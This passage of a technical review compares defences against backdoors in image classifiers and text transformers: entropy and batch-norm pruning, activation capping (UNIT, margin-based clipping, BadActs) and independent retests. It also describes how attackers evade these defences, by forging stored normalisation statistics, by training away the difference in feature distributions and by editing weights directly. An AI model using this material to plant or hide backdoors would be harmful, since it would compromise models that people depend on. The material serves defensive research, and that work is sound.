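BNP reduced attack success to between 0.6% and 4.3% for all seven attacks. EP reduced it to 10.2% for CLA, 6.4% for Blended, and less than 2% for the other five. Neither method lowered clean accuracy by more than 1.4 points. Refool's success rate after EP was 0.7% here, compared with 8.9% in ResNet-18, so how hard an attack is to remove depends on the network as well as the trigger.

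Both networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *BackdoorBench* looked for trigger-sensitive neurons in networks with and without such connections. It ran equal numbers of clean and poisoned images through each network and, for each neuron, selected the images that activated it most. If most of these images are poisoned, the neuron reacts strongly to the trigger. The paper recorded the highest share of poisoned images for any neuron in each layer.

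In VGG19-BN, which has no residual connections, this share varied widely between attacks and datasets and was sometimes very low even in late layers. It was much more stable in PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-tiny, which have them. EP and BNP may therefore have less to find in a VGG network, but the share closely followed the success of the attack, so a low value may only mean that the network had not learned the backdoor well. The poisoning rate was 1% in all these tests.

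### What did other researchers find?

Retests by other groups are less encouraging. *BackdoorBench* covers both methods and reports that their performance varies with the attack and the poisoning rate. It suggests that the activation distributions themselves vary with the trigger and the poisoning rate.

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) proposes a different defence and compares it with EP on Tiny-ImageNet. EP reduced attack success to 0.1% for BadNets and 0.9% for IAB, similar to the original results. But attack success remained at 82.3% for Blended, where Zheng and colleagues had reported 0.7%, and at 83.8% for LF, an attack whose trigger is a smooth, low-frequency pattern over the whole image.

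This test also measured true-label recovery, which Zheng and colleagues did not measure. After EP, the network gave the correct label to 51% of the triggered images for both BadNets and IAB. The pruned networks correctly classified between 52% and 57% of clean images, so when EP disables a backdoor, most of the triggered images that the network could otherwise recognise regain their correct labels. For Blended and LF, recovery was only 9% and 10%.

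The choice of threshold is one likely reason EP did so much worse against Blended here than in the original test, given how strongly it affected EP in *BackdoorBench*. The structure of the network may be another. *BackdoorBench* uses PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18 that places batch normalisation and ReLU before each convolution. The first BN layer in a block receives the combined output of several earlier blocks instead of the output of a single convolution, so a suspicious channel there doesn't correspond to one filter that the defender can remove. If a retest used this network, EP would have worked on partly different neurons from those in the original experiments.

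The comparison also has weaknesses. Researchers who propose a new defence have little reason to tune an older one. Three of the four researchers behind *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* also worked on *BackdoorBench*, so the two sets of results may rely on the same code. The failure against Blended is still concerning, because this attack dates from 2017 and the original paper treats it as nearly solved.

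Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, and did not propose a defence of their own. They tested 16 defences, including BNP, against eight attacks on three datasets and four types of network, in 122,236 experiments. Most of the newer defences did not substantially improve on two early ones in average performance or consistency.

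Their 2025 paper notes that later pruning methods had rarely beaten fine-pruning consistently. This conflicts with the original CIFAR-10 results, in which fine-pruning left attack success above 65% for four of the seven attacks and BNP never left more than 7.1%. The 2025 retest does not include EP or BNP, but fine-pruning did better than ANP there. With 10 benign images per class, median attack success was 6% after fine-pruning and 25% after ANP. Beating fine-pruning in one set of experiments is therefore weak evidence that a method will beat it elsewhere.

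Such disagreements are common in this field. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025 tested backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet-1K. Only about 5% of the papers reported running time. Zheng and colleagues reported it and used seven attacks, while most papers used one to five. But their two datasets contain only small images, and both of their networks are residual.

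Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on other defences, using each method's default settings. Many defences that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet-1K, where some left the attack intact and others reduced clean accuracy to almost zero. The default settings probably made some defences look worse than they are, as the researchers acknowledge, but a defender who can't measure attack success may have little choice but to use them.

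They also repeated one BadNets test ten times, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied greatly between runs for more than half of them. Zheng and colleagues give a single figure for each combination of attack and defence, with no measure of this variation. Against the BadNets patch, the difference in attack success between EP (0.9%) and BNP (1.6%) is therefore too small to show which is better, but the drop from 100% to either figure is far too large to be due to chance.

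## When do the two signals fail?

Both signals require a visible difference between benign and poisoned values, and data or stored statistics that record this difference accurately. Either requirement can fail by accident, and an attacker who knows the methods can interfere with both.

### Too little poison

In the running example, the trigger moves a backdoor neuron's values from around 0 to around 6. These shifted values change the neuron's overall distribution less when a smaller share of the training set is poisoned. The table shows how far the neuron's standardised entropy falls below the Gaussian maximum, and how far its stored statistics diverge from those of benign images.

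| Poisoning rate | Entropy deficit (nats) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

As the poisoning rate ρ falls, the divergence shrinks much faster than the entropy deficit. At low rates, the poisoned images add v ≈ 36ρ to the neuron's variance, and the divergence is roughly v²/4, so reducing ρ tenfold reduces the divergence about a hundredfold. The entropy deficit falls roughly in proportion to ρ.

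Sampling error therefore limits BNP first. With 500 benign images and one value per image, a harmless neuron has an estimated divergence of about 0.002 by chance. The backdoor neuron's divergence is well above this at a poisoning rate of 1% but far below it at 0.1%. To have the same margin at 0.1% as at 1%, the defender would need about 34,000 benign images.

EP has far more images to work with, but it can prune harmless neurons that have unusual distributions. The earlier example was a layer of 512 neurons with one backdoor neuron and ten class-selective neurons, such as the frog detector. At a poisoning rate of 10%, EP removed all eleven. At 1%, the class-selective neurons still have an entropy of 1.02 nats, because the number of frog images hasn't changed, and the cut-off stays at about 1.25. The backdoor neuron's entropy rises to 1.32, above the cut-off, so EP prunes the ten harmless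 neurons and leaves the backdoor in place.

Zheng and colleagues tested both methods at three poisoning rates on CIFAR-10, always with u = 3. The table gives the attack success rate (%) with no defence, after EP, and after BNP.

| Attack | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets A2O | 99.9 / 0.9 / 2.2 | 100.0 / 0.8 / 0.7 | 100.0 / 0.9 / 1.6 |
| BadNets A2A | 88.6 / 0.7 / 8.0 | 92.8 / 0.7 / 5.6 | 93.9 / 0.6 / 0.7 |
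| CLA | 4.7 / 0.7 / 0.8 | 92.2 / 15.9 / 12.1 | 98.8 / 0.9 / 7.0 |
| WaNet | 46.8 / 14.2 / 1.2 | 94.6 / 10.1 / 1.8 | 99.7 / 2.8 / 3.4 |
| Blended | 99.6 / 2.3 / 2.4 | 81.3 / 5.5 / 9.2 | 99.6 / 2.2 / 2.7 |
| Refool | 99.6 / 24.1 / 21.2 | 98.0 / 4.5 / 2.1 | 98.4 / 8.9 / 6.5 |
| IAB | 64.0 / 5.2 / 4.2 | 65.5 / 1.8 / 2.1 | 97.9 / 0.9 / 0.6 |

Both methods work better than the example suggests, and at a 1% poisoning rate they still remove most of the BadNets and Blended backdoors. They clearly fail against Refool, where about a quarter of reflected images still trigger the attack after EP and about a fifth after BNP. CLA doesn't work at 1% even without a defence, so its low success rates there aren't evidence of how well either method works.

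The results don't worsen steadily as the poisoning rate falls. Both methods do better against Refool at 5% than at 10%, and BNP does best against WaNet at 1%. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because each figure seems to come from a single trained network and, without a defence, the Blended attack is unexpectedly weaker at 5% than at 1%.

BNP's effect on clean accuracy is more regular. Averaged over the seven attacks, the loss grows from 0.4 points at a poisoning rate of 10% to 0.7 at 5% and 1.3 at 1%. A relative cut-off would produce this pattern, because it drops when no neuron has an extreme divergence.

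A low poisoning rate can help an attacker against other defences too. *BackdoorBench* tested five rates from 0.1% to 10% and found that attack success after fine-tuning often rose with the rate and then fell sharply. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) tries to isolate poisoned images early in training. With a clean-label attack at a 5% poisoning rate, none of the 500 images it isolated were poisoned, but at 10% all of them were. CLA, an attack of the same kind, was also hardest for EP and BNP at 5%.

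A defender who controls training can try to stop the network from learning the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a decoy, a short side branch that runs from the input straight to the classifier. It trains both branches together, then discards the side branch. A trigger is simpler to learn than the difference between a frog and a truck, so the side branch tends to learn it first. Extra terms in the loss then push the two branches to learn different things. The method needs no clean images, so it suits the same defender as EP, and it doesn't require the poisoned group to stand out in any neuron's distribution.

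### Imperfect reference images

BNP assumes that the defender's images resemble the benign part of the training data. In the earlier distortion test, replacing 10% of the images lowered BNP's clean accuracy by up to 2.6 points. Zheng and colleagues ran the same test on EP, which lost at most 0.7 points. Attack success after EP stayed below 1% with all four distortions: altered colours with rotation, speckled noise, warping and artificial snow.

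The direction of the KL divergence may explain much of the difference. Suppose a harmless neuron reacts to snow exactly as the backdoor neuron reacts to the trigger, and 10% of the reference images contain snow. The reference values now have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 4.24, while the stored values are 0 and 1. The divergence is

$$\ln\frac{1}{2.059} + \frac{4.24 + 0.36}{2} - \frac12 \approx 1.08$$

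The backdoor neuron scores only 0.38, although the two neurons have equally large mismatches in opposite directions. BNP penalises a neuron more heavily when the reference data are more spread out than the training data. Snow also covers the whole image, so its effect isn't diluted across the channel's map the way a small patch's effect is.

With ten such snow-sensitive neurons in a layer of 512, the cut-off at u = 3 would rise to 0.47, and BNP would remove all ten but miss the backdoor neuron. In the actual tests, BNP still removed the backdoor, so the distortions probably had a milder effect or affected other layers. Both methods' results on undistorted images match those for the BadNets patch, so the tests seem to cover only this attack, which is among the easiest to remove.

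EP could make a similar mistake, because a group of snowy images lowers a neuron's entropy just as a group of triggered images does. But the snow-sensitive neuron would score the same as the backdoor neuron, rather than nearly three times as high.

Triggered images among the reference images cause the opposite problem. If 5 of the 500 images carried the trigger, the backdoor neuron's divergence would fall from 0.38 to 0.26. If 50 did, the reference set would have the same mixture as the training set and the divergence would vanish. A defender should therefore not take the reference images from the suspect dataset. A defender can also check 500 images by hand, which would reveal snow or a visible patch but not a faint warping.

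### Stored statistics that cannot be trusted

At inference, a BN layer's stored mean and standard deviation and its learned scale and shift reduce to a slope and an intercept, and many sets of these four numbers give the same pair. For example, a layer with mean 0, standard deviation 1, scale 2 and shift 1 computes

$$2 \cdot \frac{x - 0}{1} + 1 = 2x + 1$$

A layer with mean 3, standard deviation 4, scale 8 and shift 7 computes

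$$8 \cdot \frac{x - 3}{4} + 7 = 2x + 1$$

The two layers give the same output for every input, so no test of the network's behaviour can show which mean and standard deviation came from the training data. BNP relies on these two numbers, but whoever supplies the weights can choose them freely. Zheng and colleagues concede that a supplier can hide backdoor neurons from BNP this way.

EP takes its evidence from values measured while running the images through the network, not from the stored mean and variance. The measured values stay the same as long as every layer computes the same function. But EP usually can't replace BNP for a defender who receives a finished model from a stranger, because that defender usually doesn't have the poisoned training set EP needs. BNP was designed for this situation, and its weakness matters most here, since a defender who trained the model personally can trust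 its statistics.

One response is to discard suspect BN layers instead of relying on their statistics. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) deals with backdoors that also mislead tools for explaining a model's decisions. It describes a BN layer that an attacker has corrupted without changing test accuracy, and its defence replaces the corrupted layers with another form of normalisation. This may repair a model, but it doesn't recover the original BN statistics that BNP needs.

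Stored statistics can also be misleading when nobody has tampered with them. *TARE* found this problem in the training settings that *BackdoorBench* uses for WaNet, the input-aware attack and BPP, which reduces an image's colour palette. These settings first lower the learning rate after 100 epochs, when training ends, so the weights keep changing at the full rate of 0.01 throughout. When the researchers switched nearly clean WaNet models to the benchmark's usual schedule, clean accuracy rose from 91.5% to 94.2%.

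They didn't test EP or BNP. But Wu and Johnson found that stored statistics are less accurate while the weights are still changing, so BNP may do worse on these three kinds of model for a reason unrelated to their triggers.

### Attackers who train the difference away

An attacker who controls training can also penalise the network for treating benign and triggered images differently. Zheng and colleagues tested this with the BadNets patch, penalising the squared difference in every neuron's pre-activation. The two strongest penalties made training collapse. With the strongest penalty that still allowed training, the undefended attack succeeded on every triggered image. EP reduced the success rate to 9.2% and BNP to 0.3%. With a penalty ten times weaker, the undefended attack succeeded only 75% of the time, and both methods reduced that to below 1%.

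They also tested two published attacks that keep the statistics of benign and poisoned features close together. ML-MMD does this at several depths of the network. WB measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the work needed to reshape one distribution into another. The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success, as percentages.

| Attack | No defence | EP | BNP |
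|---|---|---|---|
| ML-MMD | 87.5 / 98.5 | 86.3 / 3.3 | 86.9 / 36.2 |
| WB | 92.1 / 100.0 | 90.9 / 24.7 | 90.9 / 37.4 |

In every result against these attacks except EP against ML-MMD, between a quarter and more than a third of triggered images still receive the attacker's label. Zheng and colleagues write that their methods still work "with some degradation", which is fair for EP against ML-MMD but too generous for the other three results.

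BNP's results matter more here because these attacks require the attacker to change how the network trains, while in EP's setting the defender trains the network and the attacker supplies only data. EP's 3.3% would help a defender who had received both the model and its poisoned training set, which is unusual. A defender who receives only the model has to rely on BNP, and both attacks still succeed more than a third of the time after BNP is applied.

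These attacks reduce the undefended networks' clean accuracy to 87.5% and 92.1%, compared with about 94% to 95% for the ordinary attacks at the same poisoning rate. A buyer who knows what accuracy to expect from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 might be suspicious of 87.5%. An accuracy of 92.1% would be harder to judge, because an honest but hurried supplier could easily deliver a network two points below the best.

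Many defences have never been tested against an attacker who adapts to them. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and found that only about 58% considered such an attacker and only nine reported how well the attack hides. They also stress that an attack may be hidden in one place and obvious in another. WaNet is hard to see in the image but not in the network's features, whereas Adap-Blend is the reverse. They describe a newer attack, Grond, as hidden in the image, the features and the weights.

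### Can a working backdoor be statistically invisible?

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the collapses under strong penalties reflect a basic limit. They argue that the network can't tell benign and triggered images apart if it gives both the same distribution. This argument is sound for a whole layer and can be made exact.

Take all test images that are not airplanes, and compare a layer's values on these images with and without the trigger. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. One such event is that the rest of the network answers "airplane". The distance is therefore at least

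$$d_{TV} \;\ge\; \mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

where FPR is the share of these images that the network calls airplanes without the trigger. With an attack success rate of 100% and an FPR of 0.7%, the distance is at least 0.993, and 1 is the maximum. At every depth, the two groups must be almost perfectly separable. No training penalty can prevent this while the attack works.

But EP and BNP examine one neuron at a time, and the inequality applies only to all of a layer's neurons together. Suppose two neurons each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, on both benign and triggered images. Their values are always equal on benign images and always opposite on triggered ones. A later layer could use this to detect the trigger without error, although each neuron's own distribution is the same for both kinds of image.

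The inequality also compares triggered frogs with ordinary frogs, while both pruning methods measure a neuron over a whole dataset, which includes real airplanes. If a late neuron has similar pre-activations for triggered frogs and real airplanes, the frogs only enlarge a group already present in its distribution. The airplane detector from the earlier sections is such a neuron, and its divergence was 0.06 instead of 0.38.

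The argument shows that a trace must exist, but not that either method can find it. The collapses under strong penalties are also weak evidence, because training can fail for many reasons. Cheng and colleagues' penalty experiment doesn't settle the question, because they measured only the absolute difference in activations.

In their 2024 survey, Dunnett and colleagues question the evidence for BNP, saying that the original paper illustrates the mismatch with a single filter and doesn't show how the divergences are distributed across all layers. This is slightly too harsh, since the paper's appendix plots one whole layer for each of four attacks, but four selected layers are still little evidence about the rest of the network. Dunnett and colleagues also observe that most filters in the networks used to test CLP react to the trigger to some degree, with no clear gap between backdoor filters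 and the others.

### Backdoors written into the weights

Some attackers change selected weights in a finished network so that it responds to a trigger, without training on poisoned images. Zheng and colleagues mention such attacks but leave them out of their tests because the attacker needs so much control.

Neither signal is much use when an attacker adds a backdoor by editing a network after clean training. The stored mean and variance come from that training, so they match the defender's benign images unless the edit also changes how the network handles those images. If an edited neuron has values around 0 on benign images and around 6 on triggered ones, its stored mean and variance are still 0 and 1, and its divergence is 0. EP has no poisoned training set to examine, and on clean data the neuron's distribution is an ordinary bell curve.

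A careless weight edit can still show up. If the edit doubled all of a neuron's incoming weights, the neuron's benign values would have a variance of 4 instead of 1, and the divergence would be 0.81. This mismatch would indicate the edit, not poisoned data. But a defender can't count on it, because an attacker who can edit weights can also edit the stored statistics.

A backdoor written into the weights leaves no poisoned training data to find, so defenders need methods that examine the weights or the network's behaviour directly. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tests its backdoors against several such defences, including pruning, fine-tuning, clipping the largest weights and adding random noise to the weights, but it does not test them against EP or BNP.

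### Newer networks

BNP can't run on most transformers, because they have no BN layers. EP could in principle run on them, but the recent evidence comes from related methods. *BadActs* (2024) found that backdoored inputs to text models shift the activation distributions of specific neurons, so the kind of difference EP measures also occurs outside image networks. This doesn't establish that removing those neurons would be enough to disable the backdoor.

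Dunnett and colleagues (2025) tested pruning on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Their method learns a mask that removes the backdoor and an inverse mask that keeps the backdoor but removes parts needed for normal classification. On traffic signs with a 10% poisoning rate, median attack success after pruning was at most 7% for BadNets and 0.1% for BPP. For the input-aware attack, it stayed between 67% and 73%, even with 100 clean images per class. The method pruned only the embedding dimensions, the numbers that represent each piece of the image. It may have failed on the input-aware attack because that backdoor lies elsewhere in the network or is spread across more of it.

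Results on text are weaker. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tested several ways to prune a transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were a sentence structure and a writing style, not a fixed word. After pruning, 28% to 38% of triggered reviews still received the wrong label, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed between 91% and 93%. After ordinary fine-tuning, 42% of reviews with the sentence-structure trigger were still mislabelled, so pruning helped only a little.

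Abad and colleagues also found large differences between network types for other defences. Trap and Replace, which draws the backdoor into one part of the network and replaces that part, reduced average attack success on CIFAR-100 to about 7% in a DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% in a ViT-B/16. EP's success on two residual networks is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work on a transformer.

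## How does capping a neuron's activation disable a backdoor?

EP and BNP remove suspect neurons. A defender can instead keep every neuron and cap its output. If each cap is just above the neuron's normal range, it leaves the network's processing of ordinary images almost unchanged but cuts the high values caused by a trigger down to the cap. The defender doesn't have to identify the suspect neurons, because a well-placed cap does little harm to a benign one.

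In the running example, the backdoor neuron's values follow N(0, 1) on benign images and N(6, 1) on poisoned ones. A cap at 3 replaces every higher value with 3. This changes about 0.1% of the benign values but nearly all the poisoned ones, lowering their mean from 6 to 3.

The cap applies at every position in a channel's map. If the 32×32 positions were independent, about three quarters of benign images would have at least one capped value. Most of these images would lose a little activation at only a few of the 1,024 positions, so the effect on classification should still be small.

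### Why half the signal may be enough

Suppose the neuron feeds the network's score for "airplane" with a weight of 2, and the frog score is 5 points ahead on a frog photo without the trigger. The trigger adds 12 points to the airplane score, so "airplane" wins by 7. Capping the activation at 3 reduces the added points to 6, but "airplane" still wins by 1. The attack fails only if the cap is below 2.5, which 0.6% of benign values exceed. If the weight were 10, the cap would have to be below 0.5, which 31% of benign values exceed.

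Ordinary training produces this kind of surplus because the cross-entropy keeps falling as a model becomes more confident. Training therefore continues to raise the airplane score on poisoned images even after the model labels all of them "airplane".

A cap is useful only if it is close to the values that the particular neuron needs on clean images. Cheng and colleagues illustrated this incidentally when they replaced ReLU with sigmoid or tanh, whose outputs never exceed 1, and trained the networks on data with a BadNets patch. The attack still succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. With caps set close to each neuron's clean values, attack success fell to 5.3% for sigmoid and 6.0% for tanh.

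Later layers can make a cap more effective than the frog example suggests. Suppose the next neuron computes ReLU(2x − 6), where x is the backdoor neuron's output. It outputs 6 when x is 6 but 0 when x is 3, so a cap that halves x from 6 to 3 reduces the next neuron's output to 0. This next neuron outputs 0 on almost all benign images, like the dormant neurons that fine-pruning removes.

### The same rule for every neuron

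The simplest way to choose the caps is to measure each neuron's activation on clean images and set its cap at the mean plus Z standard deviations, using the same Z throughout the network. Cheng and colleagues tried this against DFST, a backdoor attack whose trigger is an abstract feature instead of a fixed pattern. Before capping, their ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 92% on CIFAR-10 and an attack success rate of 99.8%. At Z = 3.5, clean accuracy was about 90%, but 20% of the attacks still succeeded. At Z = 1.5, attack success fell to 4% and clean accuracy fell to 40%.

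The share of clean values that each rule changes helps explain the large loss of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues apply the caps after the ReLU, where a neuron that followed N(0, 1) before it has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. Z = 3.5 puts the cap at 2.4 and changes 0.7% of the clean values, while Z = 1.5 puts it at 1.3 and changes 10%. This happens in every layer.

A uniform rule also treats all high values alike, even though the classifier may need one neuron's highest values to recognise frogs, while another's may contribute nothing. A defender who could tell these neurons apart could cap the second one much more tightly.

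### How UNIT adjusts each cap

Cheng and colleagues' method, UNIT, learns a separate cap for each neuron. The defender needs clean training images, by default 5% of the training set, or about 2,500 for CIFAR-10. UNIT uses four fifths of them to adjust the caps and the rest to check accuracy.

Every cap starts at the neuron's mean plus four standard deviations. For the backdoor neuron in the running example, that is 2.7. The frog detector has values around 6 on a tenth of clean images, and its cap starts at 8.1, so those values are left unchanged. A neuron that never fires on clean images starts with a cap of 0, which has the same effect as pruning it.

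UNIT then lowers the caps by gradient descent on

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy on clean images} + \alpha \sum_k c_k$$

where c_k is the cap of neuron k. The second term pushes every cap down with equal force. The first term resists only when clean images have values above the cap and losing those values makes the classification worse. The frog detector's cap therefore stops falling when frogs become harder to recognise, whereas the backdoor neuron's cap can fall further. A hybrid neuron keeps the range it needs for normal classification and loses the part above it.

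The number α sets the strength of the downward push and starts at 0.001. After each step, UNIT measures accuracy on the held-out images. If accuracy is no more than two points below its original level, α doubles; otherwise it halves, so the caps can rise again. UNIT keeps the tightest set of caps that stays within the two-point limit, and it never changes the network's weights.

The published settings leave the size of these steps unclear. UNIT takes 50 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam changes a number by roughly the learning rate at each update, so 50 single updates would lower a cap by only about 0.05. But UNIT reduced DFST's success to 4.0% with a clean accuracy of 91.6%. This is much better than the uniform rule at Z = 3.5, even though UNIT's caps start higher. The caps must therefore have moved by a meaningful amount, either because each step covers many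 batches of images or because the network's activations are small enough for a change of 0.05 to matter.

### UNIT's results

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues tested UNIT on a ResNet-18 against 14 attacks on CIFAR-10. Average attack success fell from 98.39% to 3.20%, and average clean accuracy fell from 94.26% to 91.77%. The 2.5-point loss in accuracy slightly exceeds the two-point budget. One likely reason is that UNIT picks the tightest caps that stay within the budget on the same 500 held-out images, so accuracy with those caps tends to be higher on those images than on new ones.

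Attack success was below 7% for every attack except Adap-Blend, where 15% of triggered images still received the attacker's label. Stopping this attack also takes far more clean data than stopping the others, as Cheng and colleagues found when they varied the size of the clean set:

| Clean images | Clean accuracy, average | Attack success, average | Attack success, Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
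| 5,000 | 91.9% | 3.0% | 18.4% |
| 2,500 | 91.8% | 3.2% | 15.0% |
| 500 | 89.4% | 5.9% | 47.6% |
| 50 | 87.6% | 8.4% | 58.6% |

With 500 images, the number Zheng and colleagues gave BNP, UNIT still stops most of the attacks, but clean accuracy falls by almost five points.

A defender without a separate clean set could try to extract one from the suspect training data. *PAD-FT* (2024) does this, then learns its caps from the selected images. Any poisoned images left in the selection would weaken the defence by raising the starting caps (from 2.7 to 3.7 in the running example if 1% of the selected images carried the trigger). Training on their false labels would also favour caps that let the backdoor through.

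Low poisoning rates weaken the evidence that EP and BNP use, but they affect caps less. A cap depends only on the neuron's clean range, so it works as long as the trigger pushes the neuron above that range. Cheng and colleagues poisoned only 0.1% of the training images, about 50 in total, and the undefended attacks still succeeded at least 93% of the time. UNIT reduced attack success to 1.4% for BadNets, 0.1% for Blended and 4.1% for WaNet.

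UNIT also works without batch normalisation. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 images with a BadNets patch, then capped the outputs of each attention layer. Attack success fell from 100% to 5.78%, and clean accuracy fell from 98.44% to 95.21%. This test covered a single attack with one of the simplest triggers, so it provides little evidence of how well caps would work against Adap-Blend in a transformer.

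They also tested three attacks designed to evade UNIT, all with BadNets-style patches on CIFAR-10. The first used the penalty on activation differences described earlier, which did not help the attacker at any strength. In the second, the trigger worked on only one class of image, and UNIT reduced the attack success rate to at most 4.4%. In the third, only the exact trigger pattern worked, not noisy copies of it, and UNIT reduced the success rate to about 1%. None of these attackers trained the network with caps already in place, which would be a more direct way to prepare for the defence.

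### Limiting the classifier's confidence

UNIT penalises high caps, but a high cap isn't always dangerous. In the frog example, two backdoor neurons had the same activations, but the one with a weight of 10 needed a much lower cap than the one with a weight of 2. A penalty based only on the caps doesn't account for this difference in weight.

In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) choose caps by their effect on the network's output. They measure this effect with the classification margin, the amount by which one class's score exceeds the next highest. A successful trigger has to outweigh the evidence for the true class, so a backdoored network can usually produce an abnormally large margin for the attacker's class.

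The defender doesn't know the trigger or the target class, so the method searches for large margins in every class. It starts from images of random noise and changes their pixels by gradient ascent until the network is as confident as possible in, say, "airplane". It does the same for the other classes, then adjusts the caps to minimise

$$\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{x}\sum_{c}\big[\bar f_c(x) - f_c(x)\big]^2 + \frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_{c} M_c$$

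f_c(x) is the original network's score for class c on a clean image x, f̄_c(x) is the capped network's score, N is the number of clean images and C is the number of classes. M_c is the largest margin found for class c in the capped network. The first term keeps the scores on clean images close to their original values, and the second reduces the highest confidence any image can produce. The method alternates between finding new high-margin images and lowering the caps. It also adjusts λ to keep accuracy on the clean images above a chosen level, such as 95%.

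MM-BD, an earlier method by the same researchers, penalised the size of the caps, as UNIT does. In a 2024 comparison, Dunnett and colleagues found that MM-BD left a high median attack success rate and restored few true labels. They point out that its penalty ignores differences in scale between layers, so it may be too weak in one layer and too strong in another. UNIT penalises the sum of its caps, so in principle it has the same weakness, but the comparison included neither UNIT nor the margin-based method.

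Capping can also help detect triggered images while the network is in use. Wang and colleagues run each image through both the original and the capped network and measure how much the margin of the original answer shrinks. In the frog example with a weight of 2, the trigger gives "airplane" a margin of 7 in the original network and 1 in the capped one. Both networks give the wrong answer, but the drop of 6 indicates a trigger. A clean frog image would have a margin of 5 in both networks and a drop of 0.

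The detector fits a Gaussian to the drops on clean images and flags an image if a drop that large should occur less than 0.5% of the time. The defender keeps the original network's answer for unflagged images. For flagged images, the defender can either refuse to answer or use the capped network's best answer other than the original one.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10, averaged over several models. "Chessboard" adds a faint chequered pattern to the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 3 out of 255 levels.

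| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Caps only: attack success / true-label recovery | Caps and detector: attack success / true-label recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.4% | 2.2% / 83.6% | 0.1% / 86.0% |
| Blended patch | 95.1% | 4.0% / 85.2% | 1.2% / 86.9% |
| WaNet | 96.3% | 4.2% / 84.2% | 2.7% / 85.0% |
| Input-aware | 94.3% | 1.7% / 81.9% | 3.4% / 80.8% |
| CLA | 94.1% | 1.7% / 85.8% | 0.0% / 86.8% |
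| Chessboard | 99.3% | 26.2% / 52.1% | 0.5% / 67.4% |

The caps work well against five of the six attacks and restore most of the true labels, but they lower clean accuracy by about two to three points. Against the chessboard pattern, attack success varied between models with a standard deviation of 36 points.

The detector's attack success rates are very low partly because it rules out the original answer whenever it flags an image. The attack on that image then can't succeed, even if the new answer is also wrong. True-label recovery is the better measure here, and by that measure a third of the images with the chessboard pattern are still misclassified.

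False alarms have the opposite effect, because a flagged clean image always loses its correct label. Clean accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.9 points with the detector. Since unflagged images keep their original answers, at least 1.4% to 3.9% of clean images must have set off false alarms, roughly three to eight times the intended 0.5%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a small clean set gives a poor estimate of how often rare drops occur.

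Ahlers and colleagues object that both UNIT and the margin-based method require computationally intensive optimisation before a defender can use the model. The objection applies mainly to the margin-based method, which took about 274 seconds on a ResNet-18 because it repeatedly generates high-margin images. UNIT took about 20 seconds, and its caps made the network only 2.5% slower to run.

### Text models and limits in both directions

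ReLU outputs can't be negative, so an upper limit is usually enough. Other networks have outputs of either sign, and a trigger can push them down as well as up. When Wang and colleagues replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through, the BadNets trigger produced extreme values in both directions. Learning a lower and an upper limit for each channel reduced attack success from 99.98% to 4.77%.

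*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) places two limits on a neuron's input rather than capping its output, because a spiking neuron's output is always 0 or 1. Narrower limits filter out more of the backdoor but also more of the normal signal, so the defender uses a small clean dataset to find a compromise.

*BadActs* (2024) applies the idea to BERT, a transformer that classifies text and has no BN layers. It learns an interval for each output neuron of each transformer block. Like UNIT, it tries to make the intervals as narrow as possible without losing much accuracy on clean data, here about three percentage points. During use, it moves any value outside its interval to the nearest limit.

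To protect clean texts, *BadActs* changes activations only when an input looks abnormal. It checks this by counting how many neurons lie within three standard deviations of their clean mean. BERT's standard version has 12 blocks with 768 outputs each, so about 25 of these 9,216 neurons would fall outside that range on an ordinary text if their values were Gaussian. A text with many more neurons outside the range is flagged as suspicious. The default threshold flags 20% of clean texts, which is acceptable because the model still gives an answer for flagged texts.

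The original tests covered four datasets and four kinds of trigger, with 20% of the training texts poisoned. After the defence, attack success averaged 23.9%, clean accuracy was 93.1%, and 73.7% of triggered texts received their true label. The defence worked best against inserted rare words and fixed sentences, where attack success averaged 10% and 16% respectively. Attack success averaged about 35% when the trigger was a biblical writing style or a particular sentence structure.

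Some of those remaining errors are not caused by the backdoor. Rewriting a text in another style can obscure its meaning, and even a clean model misclassified 34% of the restyled texts in a hate-speech dataset. The backdoored model misclassified 47% of them after the defence, so the backdoor probably accounts for only about 13 percentage points.

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recently retested *BadActs* on BERT, with the same kinds of trigger and three of the same datasets, and found it much less effective. Average attack success was 51.1%, compared with 24.8% on those datasets in the original paper, and clean accuracy was 89.9%. Most of the difference comes from AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, where attack success averaged 71%, compared with 8% in the original paper. For the rare-word trigger, it was higher with the defence (93%) than without it (84%).

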